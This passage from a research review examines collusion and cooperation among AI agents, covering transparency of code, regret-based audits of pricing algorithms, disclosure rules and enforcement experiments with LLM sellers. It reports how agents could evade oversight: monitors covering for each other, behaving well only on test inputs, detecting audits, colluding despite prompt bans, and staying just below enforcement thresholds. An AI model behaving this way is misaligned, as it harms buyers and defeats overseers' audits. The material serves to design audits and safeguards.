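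The paper's experiments tested whether agents can learn this kind of cooperation. Two policies took turns training to respond as well as possible to each other's current version. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies. Both policies had the same initial training, so this is weak evidence about agents whose developers train them differently.

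### Choosing how much agents can see

Cooperation between agents is harmful when their task is to check each other. Some safety methods have one AI system criticise or monitor another, and these methods fail if the two systems cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat the visibility of agents' code as something the designer can set.

A transparency map describes how much an agent can learn about another agent's code. For each program the other agent might submit, the map specifies a belief, which assigns a probability to every available program. The first agent's program receives this belief instead of the other agent's code. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program that was actually submitted. With no transparency, the belief is the same whichever program was submitted.

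Information about an agent's code makes no difference if the agent's player can always replace the program with another that produces the same belief in the other agent but plays whichever action the player prefers. The other agent cannot respond to a change it doesn't see, so programs with fixed choices can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves well on every test input and differently elsewhere (the next section covers audits from outside).

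To measure the effect of partial information, they adapted their eight programs to work with beliefs. Each program cooperates if its belief assigns a total probability of at least α to programs it would cooperate with. They call α the caution level. The transparency level, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. In one version, the signal tends to make programs that behave alike hard to tell apart, and in the other, programs with similar code.

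The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution level α | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and a signal about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. A designer would therefore want transparency below the threshold for two monitors that should report each other or two sellers that should compete, and above it for wind turbines that should cooperate.

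In practice, it would be difficult to choose a safe level of transparency because the threshold depends on how cautious the agents are, which their owners decide. If a designer expects a caution level of 0.8 and the agents use 0.5, a signal that removes only a seventh of the uncertainty is enough for collusion. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the same open problem in logic that affects PrudentBot. If there isn't, cautious agents can also sustain full cooperation in some ranges of low transparency, so reducing transparency might make collusion possible again.

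### Language models that read programs

These results require each agent to see the other's real program, or a truthful signal about it. Deployed language models rarely meet this requirement. Many of the companies behind them don't publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. Publishing them would not be enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and memory.

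Even with full access, one model would have trouble reasoning about another. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that at least one of the two would have to take as input a model as large as itself, whereas successful models are usually far larger than their inputs. DUPOC would need to prove how a network with billions of parameters behaves, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and such networks. Simulation may be easier to adapt, since a company can let others query its model without revealing the weights. But the queried agent would need to behave as it does in the real encounter, and an agent that recognised the simulation could cooperate during it and defect afterwards.

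A more practical option is for each language model to write a short program that acts on its behalf. Other agents can read this program without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

To test how well models can read strategies' code, researchers gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced all the names with random strings. The models were less accurate on strategies that make random choices. Newer models would probably do better.

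This accuracy might be enough for cooperation. Suppose two agents in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate whenever they judge the other cooperative, and each independently misjudges any partner 12% of the time. They would average about 0.47 a round, and an agent that always played B would average only 0.27 against them, so errors at this rate would lower payoffs without making defection worthwhile. But the strategies in the test came from a public research library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader, as a dishonest designer would.

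In the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game with coins. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, the agents could read each other's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the others.

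In a simulated population, however, the outcome depended on the game. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Reading code probably did not produce this cooperation. The programs could inspect each other's code while they ran, but they did so mainly in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which works without any access to code. A one-round game, where only the code could support cooperation, would have been a better test of program equilibrium. All the agents also ran on one model, Kimi K2, and differed only in their instructions, so the experiment does not show how programs written by different companies' models would fare against each other.

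*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes replacing formal proofs with a language model that reads the opponent's code and acts on its interpretation of what the code does. This would let agents respond to programs that are too complicated for a short proof. But a model can misread a program, so agents would lose DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation, which relies on a sound proof system being unable to prove a falsehood.

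## Auditing behaviour when the algorithm is secret

Firms rarely let outsiders read their pricing software, so an auditor usually has to judge an agent by what it does. Sales records show what the agent charged and sold, but not how it would have reacted to a price cut that never happened. An auditor can compare prices with a competitive benchmark, force a price cut and watch how rivals respond, or check a seller's own records for profit it repeatedly passed up.

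### Comparing prices with a benchmark

Bichler and colleagues note that most research on algorithmic collusion uses the Nash equilibrium price of the one-round game as its benchmark. The collusion index from earlier sections also depends on this price. In a simulation, the researcher sets the costs and demand and can calculate the price exactly, but an auditor of a real market seldom knows the costs or the demand. A seller that charges 0.60 where the auditor expected 0.50 may be colluding, or may have higher costs than the auditor thought.

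An auditor who relies on prices can also suspect collusion where there is none, or miss it where it exists. High prices may be a mistake, as they were for the four GPT agents in Lee's market. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated pairs of Q-learning agents that could see whether demand was high or low before setting a price. Moderately patient agents mostly charged close to the competitive price when demand was high, because undercutting is most tempting then, and kept prices relatively high when demand was low. An auditor who checked only the periods of high demand would have found almost no sign of collusion.

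### Forcing a price cut

In the forced price-cut test, a researcher lets the agents settle, forces one to charge less for a single round, and then lets both run as before. If the rival responds with prices low enough to make the cut unprofitable, and both prices later recover, the agents behave as if they punish undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on Q-learning agents in 2020. According to Ye, their prices climbed back gradually after the cut. With Ye's own patient agents, prices instead fell quickly, often to the competitive level, stayed low for some time and then jumped back. The expected loss from every possible undercut was larger than the expected gain, in either state of demand.

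A price cut by the rival proves little by itself, since a competing seller also has reason to lower its price when another does. The return to a high price is better evidence. The auditor also needs control of the agent, or a working copy of it, because with sales records alone the auditor can only wait for a price cut to happen naturally. The test covers only deviation in action, not deviation in algorithm.

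The test can miss high prices that are not sustained by threats. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at such prices. In one version, the firms start with no information about any price, experiment for a limited time and then always charge the price with the highest estimated value. If they all happen to charge the same high price throughout the experiment, they never learn that undercutting is more profitable, so they keep charging it. The proof relies on this one chance sequence of choices, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not that it is common. The same mechanism can leave firms stuck at the competitive price.

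Some economists call this "spurious" collusion, unlike the "genuine" kind backed by punishment, but buyers pay the same in both cases. The test would also miss the seller that drew its prices from a fixed distribution, described in an earlier section.

### What a regret audit needs

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs neither a price benchmark nor control of the agent. It treats a seller as non-collusive if the seller responds approximately as well as it can to the market it faces, as measured by calibrated (swap) regret with prices as the actions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends the audit to sellers that never use some prices.

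For each round, the seller supplies three pieces of information:

- the probability with which its algorithm would have charged each price
- the price it actually charged
- the quantity it sold at that price

The auditor can work without the code or the rivals' prices, but does need to know that the seller drew its prices with the stated probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest using cryptography to verify this. If the seller has no record of the probabilities and its algorithm changes slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears within a period.

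Suppose a seller can charge 5 or 6 and sells at most one unit a round. Its algorithm charges 6 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. A typical record of 1,000 rounds might look like this:

| | Price 5 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds at this price | 100 | 900 |
| Units sold | 60 | 360 |
| Estimated sales per round | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Profit per round if a unit costs 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

To estimate how many sales the seller would have made by charging the same price in every round, the auditor divides the actual sales at that price by the probability of the seller charging it. At a price of 5, this gives 60 / 0.1 = 600 sales in 1,000 rounds. Sales at rarely charged prices get more weight, which makes the estimate correct on average but noisy.

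If the probabilities stay constant, the regret of a seller with unit cost c is

R(c) = Σ over p of π(p) × max over q of [(q − c)·x(q) − (p − c)·x(p)],

where π(p) is the probability of price p and x(p) is the estimated sales per round. At a cost of 2, replacing 6 with 5 would have gained 0.2 in 90% of rounds, and replacing 5 with 6 would have gained nothing. The seller's regret is therefore 0.18 a round.

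### Unknown costs and untried prices

The auditor may not know that the seller's cost is 2. Hartline and colleagues let the auditor choose a range of plausible costs and use the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. In this example, the gain from replacing 6 with 5 is 0.6 − 0.2c, so a higher cost makes the high price look more reasonable. With a range from 1.5 to 2.5, the lowest regret is 0.09. If the range extends to 3, the lowest regret is zero, because a seller with a cost of 3 would earn the same at either price.

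The 2024 audit also has a problem with sellers that never charge some prices, because it requires every price to have some chance of appearing in every round. A seller can meet this requirement by occasionally picking a price at random, but a shop that always charges 2.99 may not want to try 3.00.

The 2025 version drops the requirement and measures pessimistic regret instead, which is the highest regret compatible with the data. The only assumption about demand is that a higher price never increases sales. For each untried price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as it did at the nearest lower price it used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes it would have made a sale every time.

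For the shop, the auditor assumes that 3.00 would have sold as well as 2.99, which adds at most one cent of regret per sale. In the two-price example, the auditor assumes that a seller that charges only 5 would also have sold 0.6 units a round at 6, for a profit of 2.4 instead of 1.8. The seller's pessimistic regret is therefore 0.6, even though 5 is the better price. With this refinement, sellers don't have to test prices close to the ones they use, but they still have to test very different ones.

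### The pass rule and the amount of data

The seller passes if

R + δ ≤ 2r,

where R is its estimated pessimistic regret at the most favourable cost, r is the regret the regulator is willing to accept, and δ is a margin for error. If the probabilities stay constant, the margin is

δ = k × P × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k² / α) / T).

Here k is the number of prices, P is the highest price, π is the probability of the rarest price in use, α is the accepted error rate and T is the number of rounds. The margin ensures that a seller with too little data fails, so the seller has to show that it is competing.

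With r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the margin in the two-price example is about 13 after 1,000 rounds, more than twice the highest price, so no seller could pass. It falls to 0.05 after about 71 million rounds. The seller in the table then fails, because 0.09 + 0.05 is more than 0.10. A seller that does the opposite, charging 5 in 90% of rounds and 6 in the rest, has a regret of at most 0.02 and passes.

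According to Hartline and colleagues, this many rounds is enough to give two guarantees. A seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with a probability of at least 95%, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. (The proof takes the margin to be at most half of r at this point, whereas the formula gives r itself. A seller right at the limit could therefore need four times as many rounds.)

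A seller that sets one price a second would need more than two years to produce 71 million rounds, and one that changes its price every 15 minutes would need about 2,000 years. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales. It is currently impractical for something like a petrol station, and it assumes that the seller's cost never changes, which is unrealistic for petrol. The bound is cautious, since it holds even if demand changes in the most misleading way possible, and a sharper test might need much less data.

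### Why ordinary regret is not enough

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows that some collusive sellers can pass a test of ordinary regret, which is measured against only a single fixed price. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55.

Seller 1 also has private information that lets it recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It offers them a price of 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, which is also what seller 2 charges. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 a round this way. No fixed price would have earned it more than about 0.177, because a single price has to serve both kinds of buyer, so its ordinary regret is slightly below zero.

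Calibrated regret tests each price separately. If seller 1 had replaced every price of 0.66 with 0.60, and kept the low price for the other buyers, it would have earned about 0.191 a round, which is 0.013 more than it did earn. This gap shows that it was holding back from undercutting seller 2.

Sellers can keep prices high even without private information. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which neither seller has any, and one uses a mean-based learner, the type described earlier that follows past totals. The other seller can steer this learner so that both charge high prices for a fixed share of the rounds and earn more than they would in any competitive equilibrium. Both sellers' ordinary regret still shrinks to zero, so a regulator who tested only ordinary regret would pass them both.

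This cannot happen if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. Each price a seller uses must then be close to a best response to the prices its rival charged on the same occasions. When this holds for every seller, their joint pattern of prices is close to a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices while the other sellers' prices stay the same. Low ordinary regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* also notes, and that kind can include higher prices.

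### Auditing the manipulator as well

The guarantee holds only if every seller passes. In the two-seller market from an earlier section, one seller used an honest learner and the other drew its price at random, which led the learner to charge just under 1. An auditor who examined only the learner would find almost no regret, because the learner was responding as well as it could.

The other seller earned 0.37 a round, but it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. Its regret is therefore about 0.63, so it fails the audit. In this market it would fail even a test of ordinary regret, because a single fixed price just below the learner's would have earned that much.

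The calculation deliberately takes the learner's prices as they were, though the manipulating seller could correctly object that the learner would have lowered its price in response to constant undercutting. Hartline and colleagues regard an algorithm that gives up immediate profit to influence its rivals' later prices as a problem in itself.

A seller's regret does not show how much it gained from high prices. In Lee's markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents kept prices up while the DeepSeek agents earned more. At the average prices in those markets, regret would be about 0.08 a round for the Gemini agents and 0.06 for the DeepSeek agents. An auditor who pursued only the seller with the most regret would therefore choose a Gemini agent, even though the DeepSeek agents profited more.

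### Innocent failures and missed collusion

If the auditor in the two-price example knows that the cost is 2, the seller's regret is 0.2 times the share of rounds in which it charges 6. A seller that charges 6 for half the audit period before learning that 5 is the better price has a regret of 0.10 and fails, although it never colluded, but a seller that charges 5 until the last fifth of the period and then colludes at 6 has a regret of 0.04 and can pass. The audit averages over the whole period, so it cannot distinguish slow learning from occasional collusion.

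Exploration creates a similar difficulty. A seller that normally charges 5 but tries 6 in 10% of rounds adds 0.02 to its regret. Trying 6 in 1% of rounds adds only 0.002, but the auditor then needs about 84 times as many rounds for the same margin of error.

Sellers whose software is bad at maximising profit will also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues argue that this matters little, because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sensible reason to use a poor one. That argument may not apply to small shops that use fixed pricing rules.

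Some collusion can pass the audit when the auditor is uncertain about a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning agents in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the agents usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 a round at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the plausible range extended to 0.3, even though its algorithm had been given the true cost. These comparisons leave out the error margin. Each simulation ran for a million rounds, which would have been far too few for any seller to pass with the margin included.

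*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits that examine one seller's record at a time may also miss coordination that is visible only in how several sellers' bids move together. However, the paper's claim about regret audits is partly conjecture.

A pass also covers only the algorithm's behaviour during the audited rounds. A program that secretly flips a coin before the first round to decide whether to collude or compete in every round will pass if it happens to compete. Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor with only the seller's data can reliably estimate such a program's average regret over both possibilities. The same limitation applies when the program changes after the audit, or when a rival installs different software. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that sellers should have to keep passing the test, but leaves open how to run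 it continuously rather than over a fixed number of rounds.

### Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners

To learn what an agent might do in other circumstances, an auditor has to test it outside its usual market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) suggests a way to do this without source code. The auditor freezes the firms' pricing policies, determines what each would charge after every possible combination of last-round prices, and maps where each combination leads.

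In the smallest example, two sellers have three prices each, which gives nine combinations. With one pair of competitive policies, all nine lead straight to the competitive outcome. With a typical collusive pair, seven of the nine lead first to a round of low prices and then back to the high price. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning policies, a measure of how many paths pass through a single combination correlated at 0.67 with the collusion index.

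This map can reveal punishments that never occur in normal play, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn present it as a screening tool, not proof of collusion. Their measures miss policies that punish forever, like GRIM, because the high price then appears as a small, separate part of the map. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 15 prices and one round of memory, it rises from 225 for two sellers to 50,625 for four. The auditor must also check that the frozen policy is the one the firm uses, and a frozen copy does not show what the agent would learn later.

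The choice of partner can greatly change an audit's result. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's experiments, policies had an average collusion index of 0.65 with the partners they had trained with, but only 0.14 with policies from other training runs. A regulator who tested only the new pairings would have concluded that most of the policies were nearly competitive. Testing only in self-play can also hide collusion, as with the no-regret learners in an earlier section, which looked competitive when paired with themselves.

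A test partner may also lack information that the real rival has. When only one of Ye's agents could observe demand, the other responded to the informed agent's low prices in busy periods as if they were undercutting, and the resulting price wars kept prices low throughout. An auditor whose test partner lacked the demand data could cause such a price war and wrongly clear two agents that colluded in their own market.

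A sample of partners does support a limited statistical claim. If an auditor draws 59 partners at random from a population and the agent colludes with none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would collude with fewer than about 5% of that population. If the true share were higher, a sample with no collusion would occur less than one time in 20. This assumes that the auditor can recognise collusion reliably and that the agent doesn't change between tests.

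The claim does not extend to partners from outside the population, especially one designed to exploit or collude with this agent. Firms choose their software deliberately, so an agent's partners in the market are not drawn at random. Test results are also unreliable if the agent can detect that it is being tested. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that software can hide its behaviour from inspectors. Testing should therefore include the agent's actual rivals, copies of itself, and opponents designed to draw out collusion, as well as a random sample. Any of these tests can expose a harmful pairing, but passing all of them does not rule one out.

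### Cooperation outside pricing

Regret is a sensible test for sellers because society wants them to undercut each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two agents that always choose A each earn 0.5, when either could have earned 0.8 by choosing B. Each has a regret of 0.3 a round and would fail the audit. Two agents that always choose B have no regret and would pass, although they earn only 0.2 each. A regulator who applied this pricing test to agents that control wind turbines would therefore ban useful cooperation and approve wasteful behaviour.

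The test also fails to identify the culprit when one agent exploits another. If player 1 always chooses B and player 2 always chooses A, player 1 earns 0.8 and has no regret, so it passes. Player 2 earns nothing but could have earned 0.2 by choosing B, so it fails. An auditor of the wind farm would instead need to compare the group's total output with what it could achieve, and check how total output changes when one turbine's controller is replaced.

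## Disclosure, identification and enforceable rules

Rules could require owners to disclose information about their agents, from the mere fact that an agent is artificial to its full source code. More disclosure lets auditors detect more kinds of deviation, but it also reveals more secrets, some of which rivals can use to exploit the agent or collude with it.

### Naming the agent and its owner

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes agent identifiers, which accompany an agent's outputs and show that an AI agent is involved. An identifier could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Some identifiers would show only that an agent was involved, while others would point to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it).

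An identifier helps a victim find out who is responsible for a deviation, but it cannot expose the deviation by itself because it does not reveal how an agent makes decisions. With identifiers, the language models advising a population in an earlier section would not have had to inspect one another in turn to find out which model had advised a defector.

Owners can escape a bad record by replacing the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of the parameters shifted. No accepted standard defines when a modified agent counts as a new one. Attaching the record to the owner would be safer, but it would reduce privacy somewhat, because what an agent does often reveals information about its user.

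### Naming the model

An identifier could also come with what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might list the underlying model, its test results and the tools it can use. If several members' cards named the same model, the group would know that those members share the same weaknesses. The group might also be able to predict some behaviour from the model's name, such as the high opening price that every Gemini agent set in Lee's markets. But the name would not show whether an owner had changed the agent's prompt, data or memory.

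Disclosing which model an agent runs makes the agent easier to attack, because an attacker can prepare inputs known to mislead that model. A rival that knows a seller's learning rule can plan its own early prices to exploit it. Two sellers that discover they run the same model may also expect similar choices from each other. An earlier section showed that knowing they are similar can be enough for agents to cooperate, including in harmful ways.

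### Activity logs

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. An auditor could use them to detect a turbine controller that never changes its setting, or a seller that always answers a price cut with a price war, and could also use them as data for a regret audit. The auditor could not detect the payoff distortion that Shah and Marden describe from the logs, because a distorting agent acts exactly like an honest agent with different payoffs.

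The deployer can see everything an agent receives and produces, while the provider of an outside service sees only the requests it gets. Investigating a group of agents may therefore require combining logs from several companies. Chan and colleagues also discuss monitoring agents in real time without storing anything, for example by flagging agents whose prices move together. However, competing sellers' prices also move together when their costs change, so such a flag is only a reason to look further.

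Logs can contain personal data and business secrets, and some deployers promise customers not to keep them. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators only the detail they need, such as summary statistics or records without names. Users who run an agent on their own hardware can avoid a deployer's logging.

Publishing detailed pricing logs could make collusion easier, because undercutting is less tempting when rivals are likely to notice it. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding announcements of future prices, because the companies were using them as signals. A regulator should therefore collect pricing logs without sharing them with competitors.

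### Inspecting or publishing the code

An inspector who reads an agent's code can find deviations that don't show up in logs, such as a step that distorts payoffs or a parameter that differs from the agreed value. The inspector would also have to check the inputs, since an owner could distort a turbine's output readings without changing the code. If the agent uses a language model, its code reveals little about its behaviour, so the inspector would need the prompt, the memory and a working copy to test. Even if the inspection is confidential, a leak could expose a firm's most valuable software to competitors or attackers.

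If the owner publishes the code, other agents can read it too. They can then cooperate in a single round, as explained earlier, whether they control turbines or set prices. But the owner loses all secrecy, and anyone can search the program for weaknesses.

### Certifying a property of a secret program

Cryptography lets people check some facts about a program without reading it. A firm can publish a digest of its program, a short string that changes if anyone edits the program. An auditor who has tested a copy can use the digest to check that the copy matches the program the firm declared. But a digest can't show whether a change to the program matters. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves have the same weakness.

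A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. A seller could use one to show that its program drew its prices with the probabilities it reported to an auditor. Secure hardware offers similar assurance by running a program in a protected part of a chip and signing a statement that identifies the program. Chan and colleagues mention related methods for confirming where an agent came from.

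Proving that a large language model produced a certain output takes far more computation than producing it. Secure hardware is faster, but its users have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protection on such chips. Both methods also need a precisely stated property to certify. "This program does not read rivals' private data" may qualify, but whether a program will collude depends on partners that the certifier has never seen. Members of a cartel could also use certificates to prove to each other that their programs will match a high price.

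### Regulation AT

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, once sought routine access to trading firms' source code. It published the proposal, known as Regulation AT, in December 2015 and modified it in November 2016 (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). According to *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, registered firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep repositories of their source code, which CFTC staff could have inspected without a subpoena. The proposal would also have required some trading firms that held no customer funds to register with the CFTC, and it prescribed specific risk controls.

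The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the 2015 version, some of which objected to the source-code rule, the registration requirement and the uniform risk controls. In June 2020, the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the proposal and decided not to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposed access a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach", according to FIA, a futures industry association. Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against the withdrawal and questioned what the replacement would do differently.

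The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to exchanges. As the agency proposed them, the three principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent and manage disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and to promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions (Mondaq, 2020).

An exchange can apply such controls without knowing which algorithm sent an order. A limit on order size, for example, works equally well on a faulty algorithm and a malicious one. But these principles are meant to prevent disruption, and agents that collude through normal-looking orders would not trigger the controls. The CFTC did keep a form of identification. Chan and colleagues note that it collects personal information on traders above a certain volume so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.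 The source-code rule never took effect, so the episode is evidence of how strongly firms resist such access, but not of how useful it would have been.

### Mechanisms for cooperation

Rules can also change what agents gain from their choices, which requires no knowledge of how they work. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of mechanism meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents:

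- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see a new partner's recent actions. In an extended version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, each player can let a third party choose its action. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
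- Under a contract, players agree beforehand on payments that depend on their actions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how mediators and contracts work. Suppose a mediator plays A for both players if both delegate, and B for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 0.5 by delegating too and at most 0.2 by acting for itself. Whatever the other player does, delegating earns at least as much as playing B. Alternatively, suppose a contract makes anyone who plays B pay the other player 0.4. Playing A then earns more than playing B, both against a cooperator (0.5 versus 0.4) and against a defector (0.4 versus 0.2). Since A is the best choice against any partner, a player does not need to know the partner's architecture.

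Tewolde and colleagues tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points. They ran every possible combination of agents three times, except under reputation, where partners changed constantly. For mediation and contracts, the agents also proposed the terms and voted on them.

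In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the agents that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All six agents equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended history | 0.23 | – |
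| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues found that without a mechanism to support cooperation, every agent except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the large differences in results come from how the agents used these mechanisms. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Under mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

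The average score can be good even when some agents exploit others. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude scored only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. The scores after switching are also weaker evidence about mixed groups than they appear, because by then users had abandoned many of the agents that performed badly. They do show that cooperation can survive when users switch to agents that earn more. The same kind of switching nearly destroyed cooperation in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated without such mechanisms. But the *CoopEval* games had only two or three players, and none of the agents was built to exploit a mechanism.

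Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion. Two sellers could sign a contract that penalises undercutting, or let a shared mediator set both prices. A regulator would therefore want to make such arrangements available to turbine owners but forbid them to competing sellers.

### Fines for dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite kind of rule, which makes cooperation costly. Two firms sold two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival could. Every round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and larger quantities lowered prices.

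With unit costs of 40 and 50 and a price of 100 minus half the total quantity, each competing firm would make about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices would be about 63, and each firm would earn about 1,444 a round. If the firms instead divided the market, with each making only its cheaper product, each could produce 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800 a round at the buyers' expense.

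The experiment compared three conditions. In one, the agents simply maximised profit. In another, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program without a language model checked the public record of quantities for signs of collusion. A second program issued warnings and then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. It could also suspend firms, and firms could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour. Every round, the agents received a notice of their status and the possible penalties.

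The table shows the average severity of market division on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), with 15 runs in each cell.

| Pair of models | No rule | Ban in the prompt | External enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
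| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement reduced market division in all six pairings and worked as well on mixed pairs as on identical ones. It cut severe cases from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The ban in the prompt only cut them to 44.4% overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents did worse with it. Prompts are sometimes more effective. Keppo and colleagues got GPT-5 Mini agents to price almost at cost by telling them to avoid collusion. But a regulator cannot count on an instruction that works in one market to work in another.

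Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and the right-hand side is the gain from colluding for one round. In this market, the gain is about 356. The lowest fine would cost a firm that earns 1,800 about 630, so it deters collusion if the probability of a fine is at least 56% each round. With the highest fine, 20% is enough. If detection takes several rounds, the fine has to outweigh the gains from all of them.

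The agents still broke the rules even with enforcement in place. The system issued 427 fines over 90 runs, and about a quarter of the runs ended with strong or severe market division. The experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which gave the agents much more information than the written ban did.

More seriously, the severity scale measures how far firms specialise, not what buyers pay. If both firms made 30 units of each product, both prices would be 70, the same as when they divide the market. Each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition, yet the scale would show no evidence of collusion. One of the detector's signals flags firms whose quantities stay unusually similar, so it might catch this arrangement, but the main results could not show it. Profits fell by 16% under enforcement, probably in part because of the fines. An agent designed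 to evade the rules could also learn the thresholds and stay just below them.

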